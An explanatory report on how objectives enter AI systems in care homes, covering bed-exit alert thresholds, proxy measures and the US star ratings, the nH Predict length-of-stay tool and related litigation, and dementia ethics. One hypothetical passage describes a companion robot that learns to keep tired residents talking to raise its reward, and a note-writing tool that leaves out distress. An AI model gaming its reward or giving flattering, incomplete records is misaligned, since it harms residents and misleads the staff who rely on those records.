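# Setting and Checking the Goals of AI in Residential Elder Care: Resident Welfare and Efficiency

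## What AI does in care homes and where its goals come from

Residential elder care combines long-term housing with personal care for older people who can no longer live safely on their own. Americans mostly call these homes nursing homes. In Britain the usual term is care home, whether or not nurses work there. Residents need help with some mix of washing, dressing, eating, walking, using the toilet and taking medicine. A growing number of homes use artificial intelligence (AI) in that work, for example to raise an alarm when a resident gets up at night or to draft the daily notes.

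About 1.24 million people lived in 14,742 US nursing facilities in July 2025, according to *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* (2025), a data note from the health policy research group KFF. England had about 372,000 care home residents in the year to February 2023, as Simons reported in *Almost 40% of care home residents self-fund* (2023). The homes are fairly small, with an average of 47 beds according to *Caring Britain* (2026), from the directory company carehome.co.uk.

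Dementia is common among residents. In the US, 41.1% of nursing home residents and 44.1% of people in residential care communities had a diagnosis in 2022, according to the CDC's statistics page *Alzheimer Disease*. *Developing organisational capacity building for person-centred dementia care in nursing homes* cites a pooled estimate of 53% from 19 studies. Residents with symptoms but no diagnosis probably account for part of the gap. With either figure, a large share of the people these systems monitor may struggle to report pain or explain what they want.

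Most hands-on care comes from the least trained staff. KFF counted 3.85 hours of nursing care per US resident per day, of which nurse aides gave 2.3 hours and registered nurses 0.68. Aides may start work before they finish their training, which they must complete within four months. They also leave often. The scoring tables in CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) imply that about half of US homes lost more than 52% of their nursing staff in 2021. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the federal agency that pays for and regulates much of this care.)

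Care home residents often don't pay for their own care, and they almost never buy the software used in it. In the US, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is the main payer for 63% of residents. Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65, covers another 14%, mostly for short stays after hospital. In England, 37% of residents pay for themselves.

State inspectors visit US homes unannounced on behalf of CMS, and federal law requires a visit at least every fifteen months. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) found that 87% of homes had been visited in that time and 3% had not been visited since before January 2024. In England, the Care Quality Commission regulates homes (Li and Hussein, *Understanding the adult social care market in England*, 2026). More than half of English homes have had no rating in the last four years, according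 to *Caring Britain*, so a home could buy, use and replace an AI system between ratings.

### The systems in use

*Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for providers in England, describes most of the main kinds of AI used in care homes. It adds that many providers have not yet adopted any.

Care homes use sensors that produce alerts. A bed sensor signals that a resident is getting up or has left the bed. A radar unit outputs position and movement, and sometimes breathing rate, without taking a picture. A camera system labels what it detects, such as a person on the floor. An acoustic monitor flags unusual sounds at night, so fewer routine checks wake residents. Research has concentrated on this sort of monitoring. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence applications in long-term care facilities*, reviewed 38 publications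 and found that most of the work dealt with the day-to-day operation of buildings and little dealt with assessing them afterwards.

Pain recognition software detects facial muscle movements that indicate pain and combines them with a carer's checklist of other signs, such as movement and voice, to produce a score. Barratt (2025), in *What kind of intelligence belongs in aged care?*, reports that PainChek, one such tool, is used in more than 1,800 facilities worldwide. Risk prediction models output a probability or a risk band, for example for a resident's chance of falling in the next month.

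Documentation and care-planning tools write daily notes, assessments or draft care plans for staff to review. Staffing software produces rotas or forecasts how many staff hours a shift will need. Companion and reminder robots speak and move, and their speech includes prompts to drink or take a tablet. Homes in Melbourne introduced a companion robot called Abi during the COVID-19 pandemic to counter isolation.

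### Where an objective enters a system

In this report, an objective is what a system is built, tuned, instructed or paid to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Objectives are often not written down, at least not in one place. Barratt argues in an editorial that many aged-care tools maximise measurable outputs such as falls avoided, tasks completed and time saved, while comfort, autonomy and human connection are harder to quantify. The editorial is not a survey of products, so its claim is best treated as a suspicion to check against each system.

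In a hypothetical but ordinary bed-exit sensor, a strip under the mattress measures pressure. Every few seconds, software estimates how likely the resident is to be getting up, and a carer's phone buzzes when the estimate is high enough.

Developers set part of the system's objective before the home had heard of the product. They trained the model on recordings, each labeled with the answer the model learns to predict. They could have chosen "left the bed" or "fell within ten minutes" as the label. Exits happen every night and falls are rare, so exits provide far more training data. But a model trained to predict exits will flag a steady walker on the way to the toilet as readily as someone who is about to fall. The data also doesn't show whether the resident wanted to get up.

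The alert threshold is the estimated probability of an exit at which the phone buzzes. Call the estimated probability p, the harm from a missed exit M and the harm from a false alarm F. An alert is worth sending when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F / (F + M). Someone who thinks a missed exit is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 5%, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad should set it at 20%. Sensor data can't settle that ratio, because it depends on whose interests count. A false alarm sends a carer down the corridor and may ruin the resident's sleep. A factory default implies some such ratio even if nobody worked it out. The formula also favours the product, because it assumes that p is accurate, that a carer arrives in time and that a correct alert does no harm. A resident who hoped to reach the toilet in private might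 dispute that last assumption.

The manager's dashboard adds to the objective without any change to the software. If it displays the average time staff take to answer an alert, they can improve that figure by hurrying to the room, but also by silencing the alert first and going later, or by telling residents to stay in bed.

The purchasing contract can also shape the system's goals. A vendor whose fee depends on fewer falls has a reason to set the alert threshold low, so that almost any movement brings a carer, but if the contract penalises false alarms, the vendor has a reason to set it high. Buyers tend to first encounter these products through fall counts, which don't measure how much residents still walk. For example, the Department of Health and Social Care links to a case study whose title credits an AI lamp with an 84% cut in falls at one home.

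A companion robot, unlike a plain bed sensor, might have a reward function, which is a score that a learning system learns to raise by trial and error. If its developers reward it for each minute of conversation, it will gradually learn to do whatever keeps a resident talking, even when the resident is tired.

In products that contain a large language model (software that generates text from a prompt), some goals come from the vendor's standing written instructions, which residents and most staff never see. A note-writing tool told to be brief and positive may well leave out that someone cried at lunch. The bed sensor would also be subject to such instructions if its maker added a written summary for the morning shift. A summary limited to events that needed action would omit that a resident sat awake on the edge of the bed four times.

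### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

Exits, response times and falls are proxy measures, which are recordable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. Homes need them because logs don't record whether a resident had a good night. A proxy is useful as long as it changes along with what it stands for.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. A care home's fall count, for example, depends on residents' strength, their medicines, the lighting, how much help they get, how much they walk, and whether staff write falls down. When the count isn't a target, a drop usually means that residents are safer. Once it becomes one, people can lower it with exercise classes and better lighting, but also by keeping residents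 in their chairs or leaving falls off the form. Those last two methods are cheaper, and the count alone doesn't show which method was used.

This can happen without bad faith. An overstretched night worker can start using the easier method out of habit, and software can find it by searching for the highest score.

The law describes a tendency, and some targets remain reasonably reliable. It helps to read a target beside a paired measure, chosen because it worsens when the target is met in a harmful way. For falls, an obvious paired measure is the share of residents who are losing the ability to walk.

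### The Minimum Data Set and the five-star rating

American nursing homes have worked for years under published targets of this kind, which are based on one form, the Minimum Data Set (MDS). The home's own staff fill in this standard assessment for each resident, and the home sends it to the federal government. The version that CMS brought into force in October 2025 calls for an assessment by day 14 after admission, a review every quarter, a full assessment every year and another after any significant change in the resident's condition.

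CMS uses these forms and insurance claims to calculate quality measures, which are published rates for comparing homes. CMS's *Quality Measures* lists the current measures, including the shares of long-stay residents who had a fall with major injury, received an antipsychotic drug, developed pressure ulcers, lost too much weight or became less able to walk independently. Some of the measures also count toward the rating of one to five stars that each home receives on a public website.

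The rating has three parts, and health inspections count most. Homes get penalty points for each problem inspectors find, based on how serious and widespread it is. Under CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), the latest inspection cycle and the past year's complaint and infection-control inspections carry 75% of the weight. CMS then ranks homes within each state. Under its *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), the best 10% get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are divided equally among two, three and four stars. In August 2026, 40 penalty points earned a home four stars in California but one in New Hampshire.

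The staffing part combines three measures of nursing hours per resident with three measures of staff turnover.

The 2023 edition of the technical guide based the quality-measure part of the rating on 15 measures, ten of them from the MDS. A home earned points on each according to where its rate fell in the national distribution. For falls with major injury, a home got the maximum 100 points if no more than 1.34% of its long-stay residents had such a fall, and 20 if the rate was 5.15% or higher. The average US home has about 84 residents. If all of them were long-stay, one injured resident in the year would put the home in the top band and five would put it in the bottom one, so a few decisions about what to record can change its score considerably. The same edition gave up to 150 points for the measure of declining mobility, so a home that kept people seated to prevent falls could lose more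 points than it gained. Together the two work as a crude paired measure, though a fall is obvious the same night and lost mobility only shows up at a later assessment.

CMS combined the three parts in steps:

1. Start with the inspection stars.
2. Add a star if the staffing rating is five stars, or take one away if it is one star.
3. Do the same with the quality-measure rating.

The total can't go above five stars or below one, and a home with one inspection star can gain at most one more. A home with three inspection stars and middling staffing therefore finishes with four stars if its quality-measure rating is five stars, and with two if that rating is one star. *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026), from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, explains that CMS raised the thresholds for the quality-measure stars in July 2026 by half of the average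 recent improvement. A home whose performance stays the same can lose a star as a result.

Homes supply much of the data that determines their own rating, which is an obvious weakness. CMS has begun to check the forms against insurance claims, and planned to do so for the antipsychotic measure from January 2026. This change raised the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, partly because some homes had over-reported schizophrenia, a diagnosis that removes a resident from the count. When CMS tested the same approach on falls with major injury, the average rate rose from about 3.7% to over 9%, according to the provider association LeadingAge Minnesota.

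The quality measures are attractive targets for an AI system because the data already exist and the star ratings already depend on them. None is named for residents' satisfaction, loneliness or control over their day, though the measure of depressive symptoms comes closest. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* cautions families that the stars leave out important considerations, including how easily relatives can visit, and suggests that a home very close by may be a better choice than a higher-rated one far away.

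## Deciding whose interests the system serves

The right alert threshold for a bed-exit sensor depends on how much worse a missed exit is than a false alarm, and the people it affects will disagree about that. A daughter who lives two hours away might consider a missed exit 99 times as bad, which means staff should be alerted whenever the chance that the resident is getting up is at least 1%. A night worker who has to walk down the corridor for every alert might say nine times, which raises the threshold to 10%. If the software estimates a 5% chance, it would send an alert under the daughter's threshold but not the worker's.

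Neither of them is unreasonable. They differ partly because they bear different burdens. The daughter never hears the false alarms. An insurer may have to pay for a broken hip, but it doesn't pay for the time a carer spends on a false alarm. People who don't have to respond to alerts will tend to ask for more of them, so it matters who chooses the setting.

### What each party wants from the same sensor

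The positions below are based on each party's incentives, not on a survey, and individuals will differ. Some residents, for example, are so afraid of falling that they would gladly accept an alarm every time they roll over.

| Party | What they would have the sensor maximise | What that could cost the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Help when they want it, unbroken sleep, freedom to get up | Sometimes a fall that an alert would have prevented |
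| Other residents | Quiet nights, and carers who are free when they call | A slower response |
| Care workers | Few alerts, nearly all of them correct, and no blame for falls | Missed exits, or pressure to stay in bed |
| Family | Safety, and news of what happened overnight | Privacy, and the chance to take ordinary risks |
| Operator | Few recorded injuries and a good rating at low cost | Walking, if sitting still is the cheapest way to avoid a fall |
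| Insurer or state | Fewer hospital bills | Care whose benefits don't appear in billing data |

Residents, their families and the manager all benefit if a sensor prevents a broken hip. Their interests conflict when a resident gets up four times a night to look out of the window. Her son wants a message each time, her neighbour is waiting for the same carer, and the manager would prefer her to stay in bed.

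Operators and insurers can have opposing interests in how long a resident stays. A home that charges by the day gains from a longer stay, while an insurer that receives a fixed sum per member gains from a shorter one. They would therefore have reason to tune the same software for forecasting stays in opposite directions.

The table doesn't list developers, but their idea of good care also shapes the product. Neves, Omori and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating artificial intelligence in care homes*, interviewed 18 care staff, advocates and AI developers. The developers lacked experience of the daily running of care homes, which influenced their designs. Care staff either had little experience of AI or were more critical about where homes would use it. The interviewees also disagreed about what good care is, and some associated "warm" care with people and "cold" care with technology. Eighteen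 interviews are too few to show how common each view is, and none were with residents.

### Whom an agent should work for

These conflicts can go unnoticed for years with a bed sensor, but they are harder to miss with a companion robot or voice assistant, which talks with the resident and can pass on what it hears. Suppose a resident tells the robot that she skips her evening pill because it makes her dizzy, and asks it not to tell her son. The son pays for the subscription, and the home wants a complete record of her medicines.

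AI loyalty is the idea that an AI system should put the interests of the person it serves ahead of those of whoever built or bought it, much as a lawyer must with a client. Dynamic agent affiliation means the party an agent works for can change over time, for example as someone's dementia progresses.

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) asked about agents of this kind in interviews with 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and the relative who was their main carer. Participants responded to storyboards in which an agent stepped into a familiar situation. Healthy participants worried that accepting an agent might make dementia more likely, yet they wanted one that already knew them well if their memory began to fail. Participants with memory problems hoped that an agent would make them less of a burden to their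 families. They also suggested that an agent that knew their preferences well could speak up for them once they no longer could.

The study's participants lived in their own homes and were reacting to drawings, so it is weak evidence of what care home residents would accept from a real product. But it suggests a problem with one obvious form of dynamic affiliation, in which the agent answers to the resident at first and gradually switches to the family as her memory gets worse. She would lose her advocate just when these participants expected to need one. It seems better to keep the agent working for the resident throughout, and to have it learn what she wants partly from her relatives as this happens.

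An agent loyal to a resident can still consider other people's interests. A resident who hates being a burden to her daughter would presumably want her agent to save her daughter some trouble.

Chang and colleagues also cite earlier research on agents in families, which found that an agent has to settle whom it is accountable to, whether it keeps secrets and whether it takes sides. A buyer can ask a vendor these questions. If a son gets a weekly summary of everything his mother tells the robot, he is in practice the client.

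### nH Predict and the length of a stay

A long-running US dispute over nH Predict shows what can happen when it is unclear whose interests a system serves. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, often in the same building as long-term residents.

The patients in the dispute have Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more when care costs less. In 2021 Medicare Advantage covered 37% of short-stay patients and 32% of long-stay residents in nursing homes (Yun, Meyers and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Medicare Advantage Growth in Nursing Homes on Care Quality*). Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve care before they will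 pay for it.

In 2020, the insurance group UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company that developed nH Predict. The tool's inner workings are secret, but *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) relays an account in which a case manager enters details such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities. According to this account, the software then compares the patient with similar ones in a database of about six million and estimates medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

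A database of past stays records when patients left, which isn't the same as when they were ready to leave. Money is one reason for the gap. Under traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, the patient's daily charge rises steeply around day 20. In *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) tested whether that jump changes how long people stay. A model trained on discharge dates can't distinguish someone who goes home to avoid the charge from someone who has recovered.

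Stays can also be longer than necessary, since a facility that charges by the day has a reason to keep people. A patient with a healthy spouse can leave sooner than one with the same injury who lives alone. And if an insurer stops paying because of the tool's forecast and the patient goes home, the database gains another short stay. A vendor that retrained the tool on those records would get shorter forecasts, partly because earlier forecasts had shortened stays.

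Average stays also change faster than patients' needs plausibly could. In *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) matched groups of patients from different years. The average facility stay in their traditional Medicare group fell from 35.5 days in 2015 to 26.2 in 2021. A model trained on the 2015 stays would tend to predict a stay about nine days longer for the same patient than one trained on the 2021 stays.

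Even a perfect forecast of the average would be wrong for many individuals. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. naviHealth's tool predicted that she would stay 16.6 days. Two days before the denial of payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Payment stopped on day 17. If 16.6 days was the median for patients like her, half of them stayed longer.

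STAT also reported, based on internal documents, that UnitedHealth managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The goal presumably applied to an average over many patients, but then stays longer than projected would have to be offset by shorter ones. A goal like this turns forecasts into quotas and makes them look accurate, because staff are working to meet them.

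### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, its insurer UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Lokken, a 91-year-old man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a longstanding critic of US health insurers.

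The plaintiffs allege that the companies relied on nH Predict's estimates instead of treating doctors' judgment, and so cut off care that patients still needed. They also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts. Plaintiffs paid up to $70,000 of their own money to continue care, the Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

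Potter explains that the 90% error rate people often quote from the nH Predict lawsuit is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that, by the plaintiffs' account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The error rate among them may well be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some patients are too ill or confused to fight an insurer.

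UnitedHealth replies that the tool doesn't decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, said that qualified physicians determine what is medically necessary, "not AI", as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Optum describes nH Predict as a care-support tool whose results it shares with providers and carers to guide recovery planning. In 2023 a naviHealth spokesperson called the length-of-stay predictions "estimates only", according to Medical Xpress (2023). At the time, the company was telling health plans on its website that its technology could significantly reduce their costs.

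Even if this reply is true, a doctor can sign every decision and still rely on the predicted length of stay, especially if an employer tracks how closely actual stays match it. In Walter's case, a medical director made the argument, and the forecast was part of it. Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. A plan could meet this requirement on paper while its staff still had a reason to aim for the predicted date.

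The court has not yet ruled on whether the companies used the tool wrongly. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The case now depends on whether UnitedHealth kept the promises in its insurance contracts.

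In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over its analyses of nH Predict, papers from its internal AI review board, and performance and pay records for the care coordinators and medical directors. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code. If a system's objective includes what people are paid to achieve, the plaintiffs could learn more about it from the pay records than from the code.

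The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the judge allowed the defendants to amend their answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. On 4 September the defendants filed UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), in which they deny nearly all the allegations. They admit that Lokken's medical records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022 and that his plan didn't cover the services he received after the denial. At that point the court had not certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other patients.

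*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides some of the most revealing evidence from outside the case. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the approval process. In late 2022, one of its working groups explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. The staff found the figures troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible, and the timing alone can't show which was.

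The same investigation found that the insurer CVS tested a model for inpatient admissions that its developers had built to "Maximize Approvals". CVS rejected that objective after concluding that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought it should deny.

### Denials, appeals and what happens to patients

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG), gives figures for the wider industry, based on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

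At these rates, 1,000 requests lead to 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. So in at least 17% of denials, the insurer first refused care that it later agreed to cover. The true share of mistaken denials could be far higher if many of the 98 that nobody appealed were also mistaken. It could also be somewhat lower if some reversals happened because the provider sent better paperwork the second time.

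NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. But these figures concern admission to a facility, while the Lokken dispute is over when payment for a stay ends. They also don't show that an algorithm made any of the denials. NaviHealth's higher denial rate could come from its staff, its rules or the mix of patients it handled.

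The most worrying finding for care homes is that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. A resident who comes back from hospital with a broken hip may need daily therapy that ordinary residential care doesn't include, though an insurer might reason that the resident already has a bed and nurses. A denial can also leave Medicaid or the family to pay. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out why the rates differed, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

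Denials would matter less if patients did as well with less care, and there is decent evidence that many do. A simple comparison of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare would mislead, because different kinds of people choose each. Roy and colleagues at least partly avoided this problem by using the growth of Medicare Advantage between 2015 and 2021. They identified Medicare Advantage members in 2021 who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015 and had therefore probably switched because private plans had become more available. They then compared how outcomes changed for this group and for similar patients who stayed in traditional Medicare.

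Facility stays fell by 6.3 days more in the Medicare Advantage group than in the comparison group. The chance of returning to hospital within 100 days was 1.5 percentage points lower, and the chance of dying was 0.3 points lower. The share of facility patients who regained some ability in everyday tasks, such as washing and dressing, was 2.7 points higher. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania where some of the researchers work, estimated that cutting traditional Medicare stays to match could save $3.4 billion a year.

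Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study of nH Predict itself that supports the same conclusion. Use of post-acute care fell by 13% after insurers adopted the tool. Patients were about as likely to enter a facility as before, but the share who stayed more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%, which implies a drop from roughly 13% of patients to under 6%. The fall was steeper in for-profit facilities, so some of the lost days had probably benefited the facility more than the patient. Deaths and readmissions didn't rise. If this is right, critics of nH Predict have to accept that much of the care it cut had little medical benefit.

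Roy and colleagues had no patient-reported outcomes, so they couldn't tell whether patients felt ready to go home. They warn that shorter stays may shift work onto unpaid relatives. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital, in a nursing facility or under home health care in the previous 100 days, which probably removed most people who already lived in a nursing home, the group with the 40% denial rate. They compared types of insurance, so their results can't isolate the effect of an algorithm.

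A short facility stay can also follow a long wait in the hospital. AJMC (2025) reported that after the pandemic began, hospital stays lengthened more for Medicare Advantage patients than for those in traditional Medicare, particularly for patients being discharged to a skilled nursing facility.

Some evidence points to harm. *Association of Medicare Advantage Enrollment With Post‐Acute Care Use*, a 2026 study of older people with a stroke or hip fracture, found that Medicare Advantage members used rehabilitation hospitals less and, in areas where those hospitals had been heavily used, were more likely to die. For stroke patients who went home with home health care, 30-day mortality was 7.1% higher in relative terms, according to Home Health Line. This doesn't necessarily contradict Roy and colleagues, whose study had to exclude rehabilitation hospitals. Trimming the end of a long nursing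 facility stay may do little harm, even though withholding intensive rehabilitation after a stroke is harmful.

### Naming the primary beneficiary

Patients and insurers can both gain from a shorter stay, up to a point, but a forecast based on past stays can't show where that point is for a particular patient. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whose interests take priority when the two conflict. The person choosing or reviewing a system can record this decision in writing, starting by naming the system's primary beneficiary. For most care home systems, that should be the resident whom the system monitors or advises. For rota software, which affects many residents at once, it is the residents as a group. If a vendor names "all stakeholders" as the beneficiary, the buyer should ask what the system does when two of them disagree.

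The next step is to write down what each of the other parties may trade against the beneficiary's interests and what it may not. For the bed sensor, the entries might look like this:

- **Other residents and care workers** may limit the resident's freedom to prevent real harm to themselves, for example with an alert when someone who has hit a neighbour leaves the room at night. They may not keep a resident in bed because the alerts are a nuisance. Staff workload can still affect how many alerts are workable.
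- **Family** may receive whatever the resident agrees to share. They may not have the sensitivity turned up over the resident's objection just for their own peace of mind.
- **The operator** may pick the cheaper of two settings that serve the resident equally well. It may not count a fall as prevented if staff prevented it by keeping the resident in a chair.
- **The insurer or state** may limit what it spends on the system. It may not make payment depend on a fall count that ignores how much residents still walk.

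Spending limits need the most careful wording. No insurer or state can pay for unlimited care, and a cap on days of care may be defensible if the payer presents it openly as a cap, not as an estimate of what the patient needs. Patients and their families can recognize a spending rule and argue about it, but a number that looks clinical is much harder to challenge.

For a tool like nH Predict, the patient would be the primary beneficiary. The insurer could use the forecast to plan a discharge and to choose which cases a clinician reviews first. It would not be allowed to cite the forecast as a reason to stop paying, reward or discipline staff based on whether their decisions match it, or consider how likely the patient is to appeal.

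A reviewer can then check the written statement against daily practice, for example by looking at what happens when a patient is about to leave much earlier than the tool predicted. If only long stays trigger a review, the tool serves the payer's interests. To serve the patient's interests, it would also flag early departures, such as an 85-year-old going home to an empty flat on day nine.

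## Defining a resident's interests and choosing a measure of them

A system that puts the resident first still needs some idea of what is good for her. Philosophers have three main candidates. One is felt experience, where a life goes well when it is pleasant to live. Another is satisfied preferences, where it goes well when people get what they want, even if it doesn't feel especially good. The third is the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. A resident who is allowed to go outside but can't manage the step lacks that capability.

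Ruth, an invented resident, is 86 and has moderate dementia. On a free afternoon, she is happiest in the lounge with an old musical on. But she asks to walk in the garden alone, though she tends to get lost and come back cold and upset. Her physiotherapist would send her to a strength class. Ruth dislikes the class, but without it she probably won't be able to get out of a chair by herself in a year.

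The musical is best for Ruth if her interests are defined by how she feels, the garden if they are defined by her preferences, and the class if they are defined by her capabilities. A path that loops back to the door might also serve her capabilities, since it would let her walk alone. An activity-planning tool would give her a different afternoon depending on whether it aimed at smiles, requests granted or mobility kept, and its vendor could honestly claim in each case to have designed it for her wellbeing.

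None of these works alone as a target. Sedation can make a day feel pleasant, and people can come to want only what they expect to get. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. One nursing home resident admitted that she had a bad reputation for never ringing her bell. Judged by a count of unanswered calls, she would appear to have every wish met, whether she likes to manage alone or has stopped expecting help. Somebody also has to choose which capabilities matter, and that person may care more about Ruth's leg strength than she does.

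The three often agree. Untreated pain is bad for Ruth on any of them, and so is loneliness she would like to end. When they disagree, whoever sets the target can at least record which one they followed.

### Earlier values and present wishes

Preferences raise a further problem when dementia changes them. As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. He described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her as a test case. In Dworkin's version, Margo had once signed an advance directive, a written instruction for when she could no longer decide, that refused lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. The question is whether her doctors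 should let her die now that she needs such treatment.

Dworkin (1986) had already pointed out that one can consider a person with dementia as she is now, or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the final stage. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he defended the whole-life view with two arguments and concluded that doctors should follow the directive.

Dworkin thought we respect people's autonomy because choosing lets them live by their own sense of who they are and what matters. The reason can't be that people always know what is good for them, since we let them smoke. He thought that someone with advanced dementia can no longer live by such a sense, and that doctors should therefore respect the last choice she made while she could.

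His other argument concerns Margo's own good. Dworkin separated experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in seeing what one values become real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives Dworkin's example of a sailor who cares about his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for the sailor's sake even after he dies. Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia is also a critical interest. She can't think about it any more, but Dworkin held that it is still hers and that it matters more than her pleasure in painting.

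In a 1986 article quoted in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argued that the interests of patients who can't decide for themselves depend on their present physical and mental capacities, so they don't keep interests they can no longer understand. She called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect many patients with severe impairments, though both may be part of the average person's wellbeing. She also appealed to the theory that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. If dementia breaks that continuity, the woman who signed the directive was a different person from Margo and has no more authority over her than a stranger would.

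Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, drew from this the fairly limited conclusion that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dresser's later slides in *Advance Care Planning* add that people who sign such directives face barriers to an informed choice and are bad at predicting what life with dementia would be like.

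The point about prediction seems stronger than the one about identity. Franklin-Hall notes that people can lose a former value and still keep so much of their memory and personality that it would be hard to call them someone new. But Dworkin has an answer on prediction too, since Margo may have known that she would be cheerful and still objected to ending her life that way. Bad predictions undermine a directive only if the directive was based on expected suffering.

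In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes a different premise, that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She argues that many of them still value things and don't merely want them. According to Carter, Jaworska identifies three signs of valuing something: people think they are right to care about it, their self-worth is tied to it, and they want it to happen whether or not they experience it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be convinced that helping others is good but be too confused to work out how to do it. On Jaworska's view, others should help her act on that conviction and should not replace it with the values she held ten years ago.

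Carter also sides with the present Margo, arguing that decision-makers should look for what a patient authentically prefers, including her settled dispositions now. On this view, in simple cases they should choose a painless treatment that would save a contented patient's life, even against her directive. Doctors also seem to favour present preferences. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh contrasts this clinical practice with the received view among philosophers, which favours earlier preferences.

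Franklin-Hall's example of Mr Amato is more useful here, because few AI systems in care homes make life-or-death decisions. Mr Amato has Alzheimer's, has made friends in his care home and doesn't mind walking around half-dressed or having little privacy in his room. Staff find it easiest not to worry about this either. His children remember that he used to think privacy was essential to living with dignity. Franklin-Hall's test is whether Mr Amato can still understand what he used to value and why. If he can and no longer cares about privacy, he has changed his mind. If he can't, he never revised the value, so it still counts alongside whatever he enjoys now.

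His case is also easier than Margo's, because following her earlier values would lead to her death, while closing his door does him almost no harm. A reasonable working rule is to honour a resident's earlier values when doing so does her little harm today, and to follow her present feelings when she would otherwise suffer or resist. If a man who once guarded his privacy now waves at the bedroom camera, a radar unit that detects falls equally well is still the better choice. But if a woman who always despised television now loves it, her companion robot should put it on.

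Some of Chang and colleagues' participants wanted an agent that had started learning about a resident before her memory failed. Such an agent would have years of evidence about her earlier values but perhaps very little about her new ones, so its developers would need to give her recent reactions extra weight.

### Three legal tests

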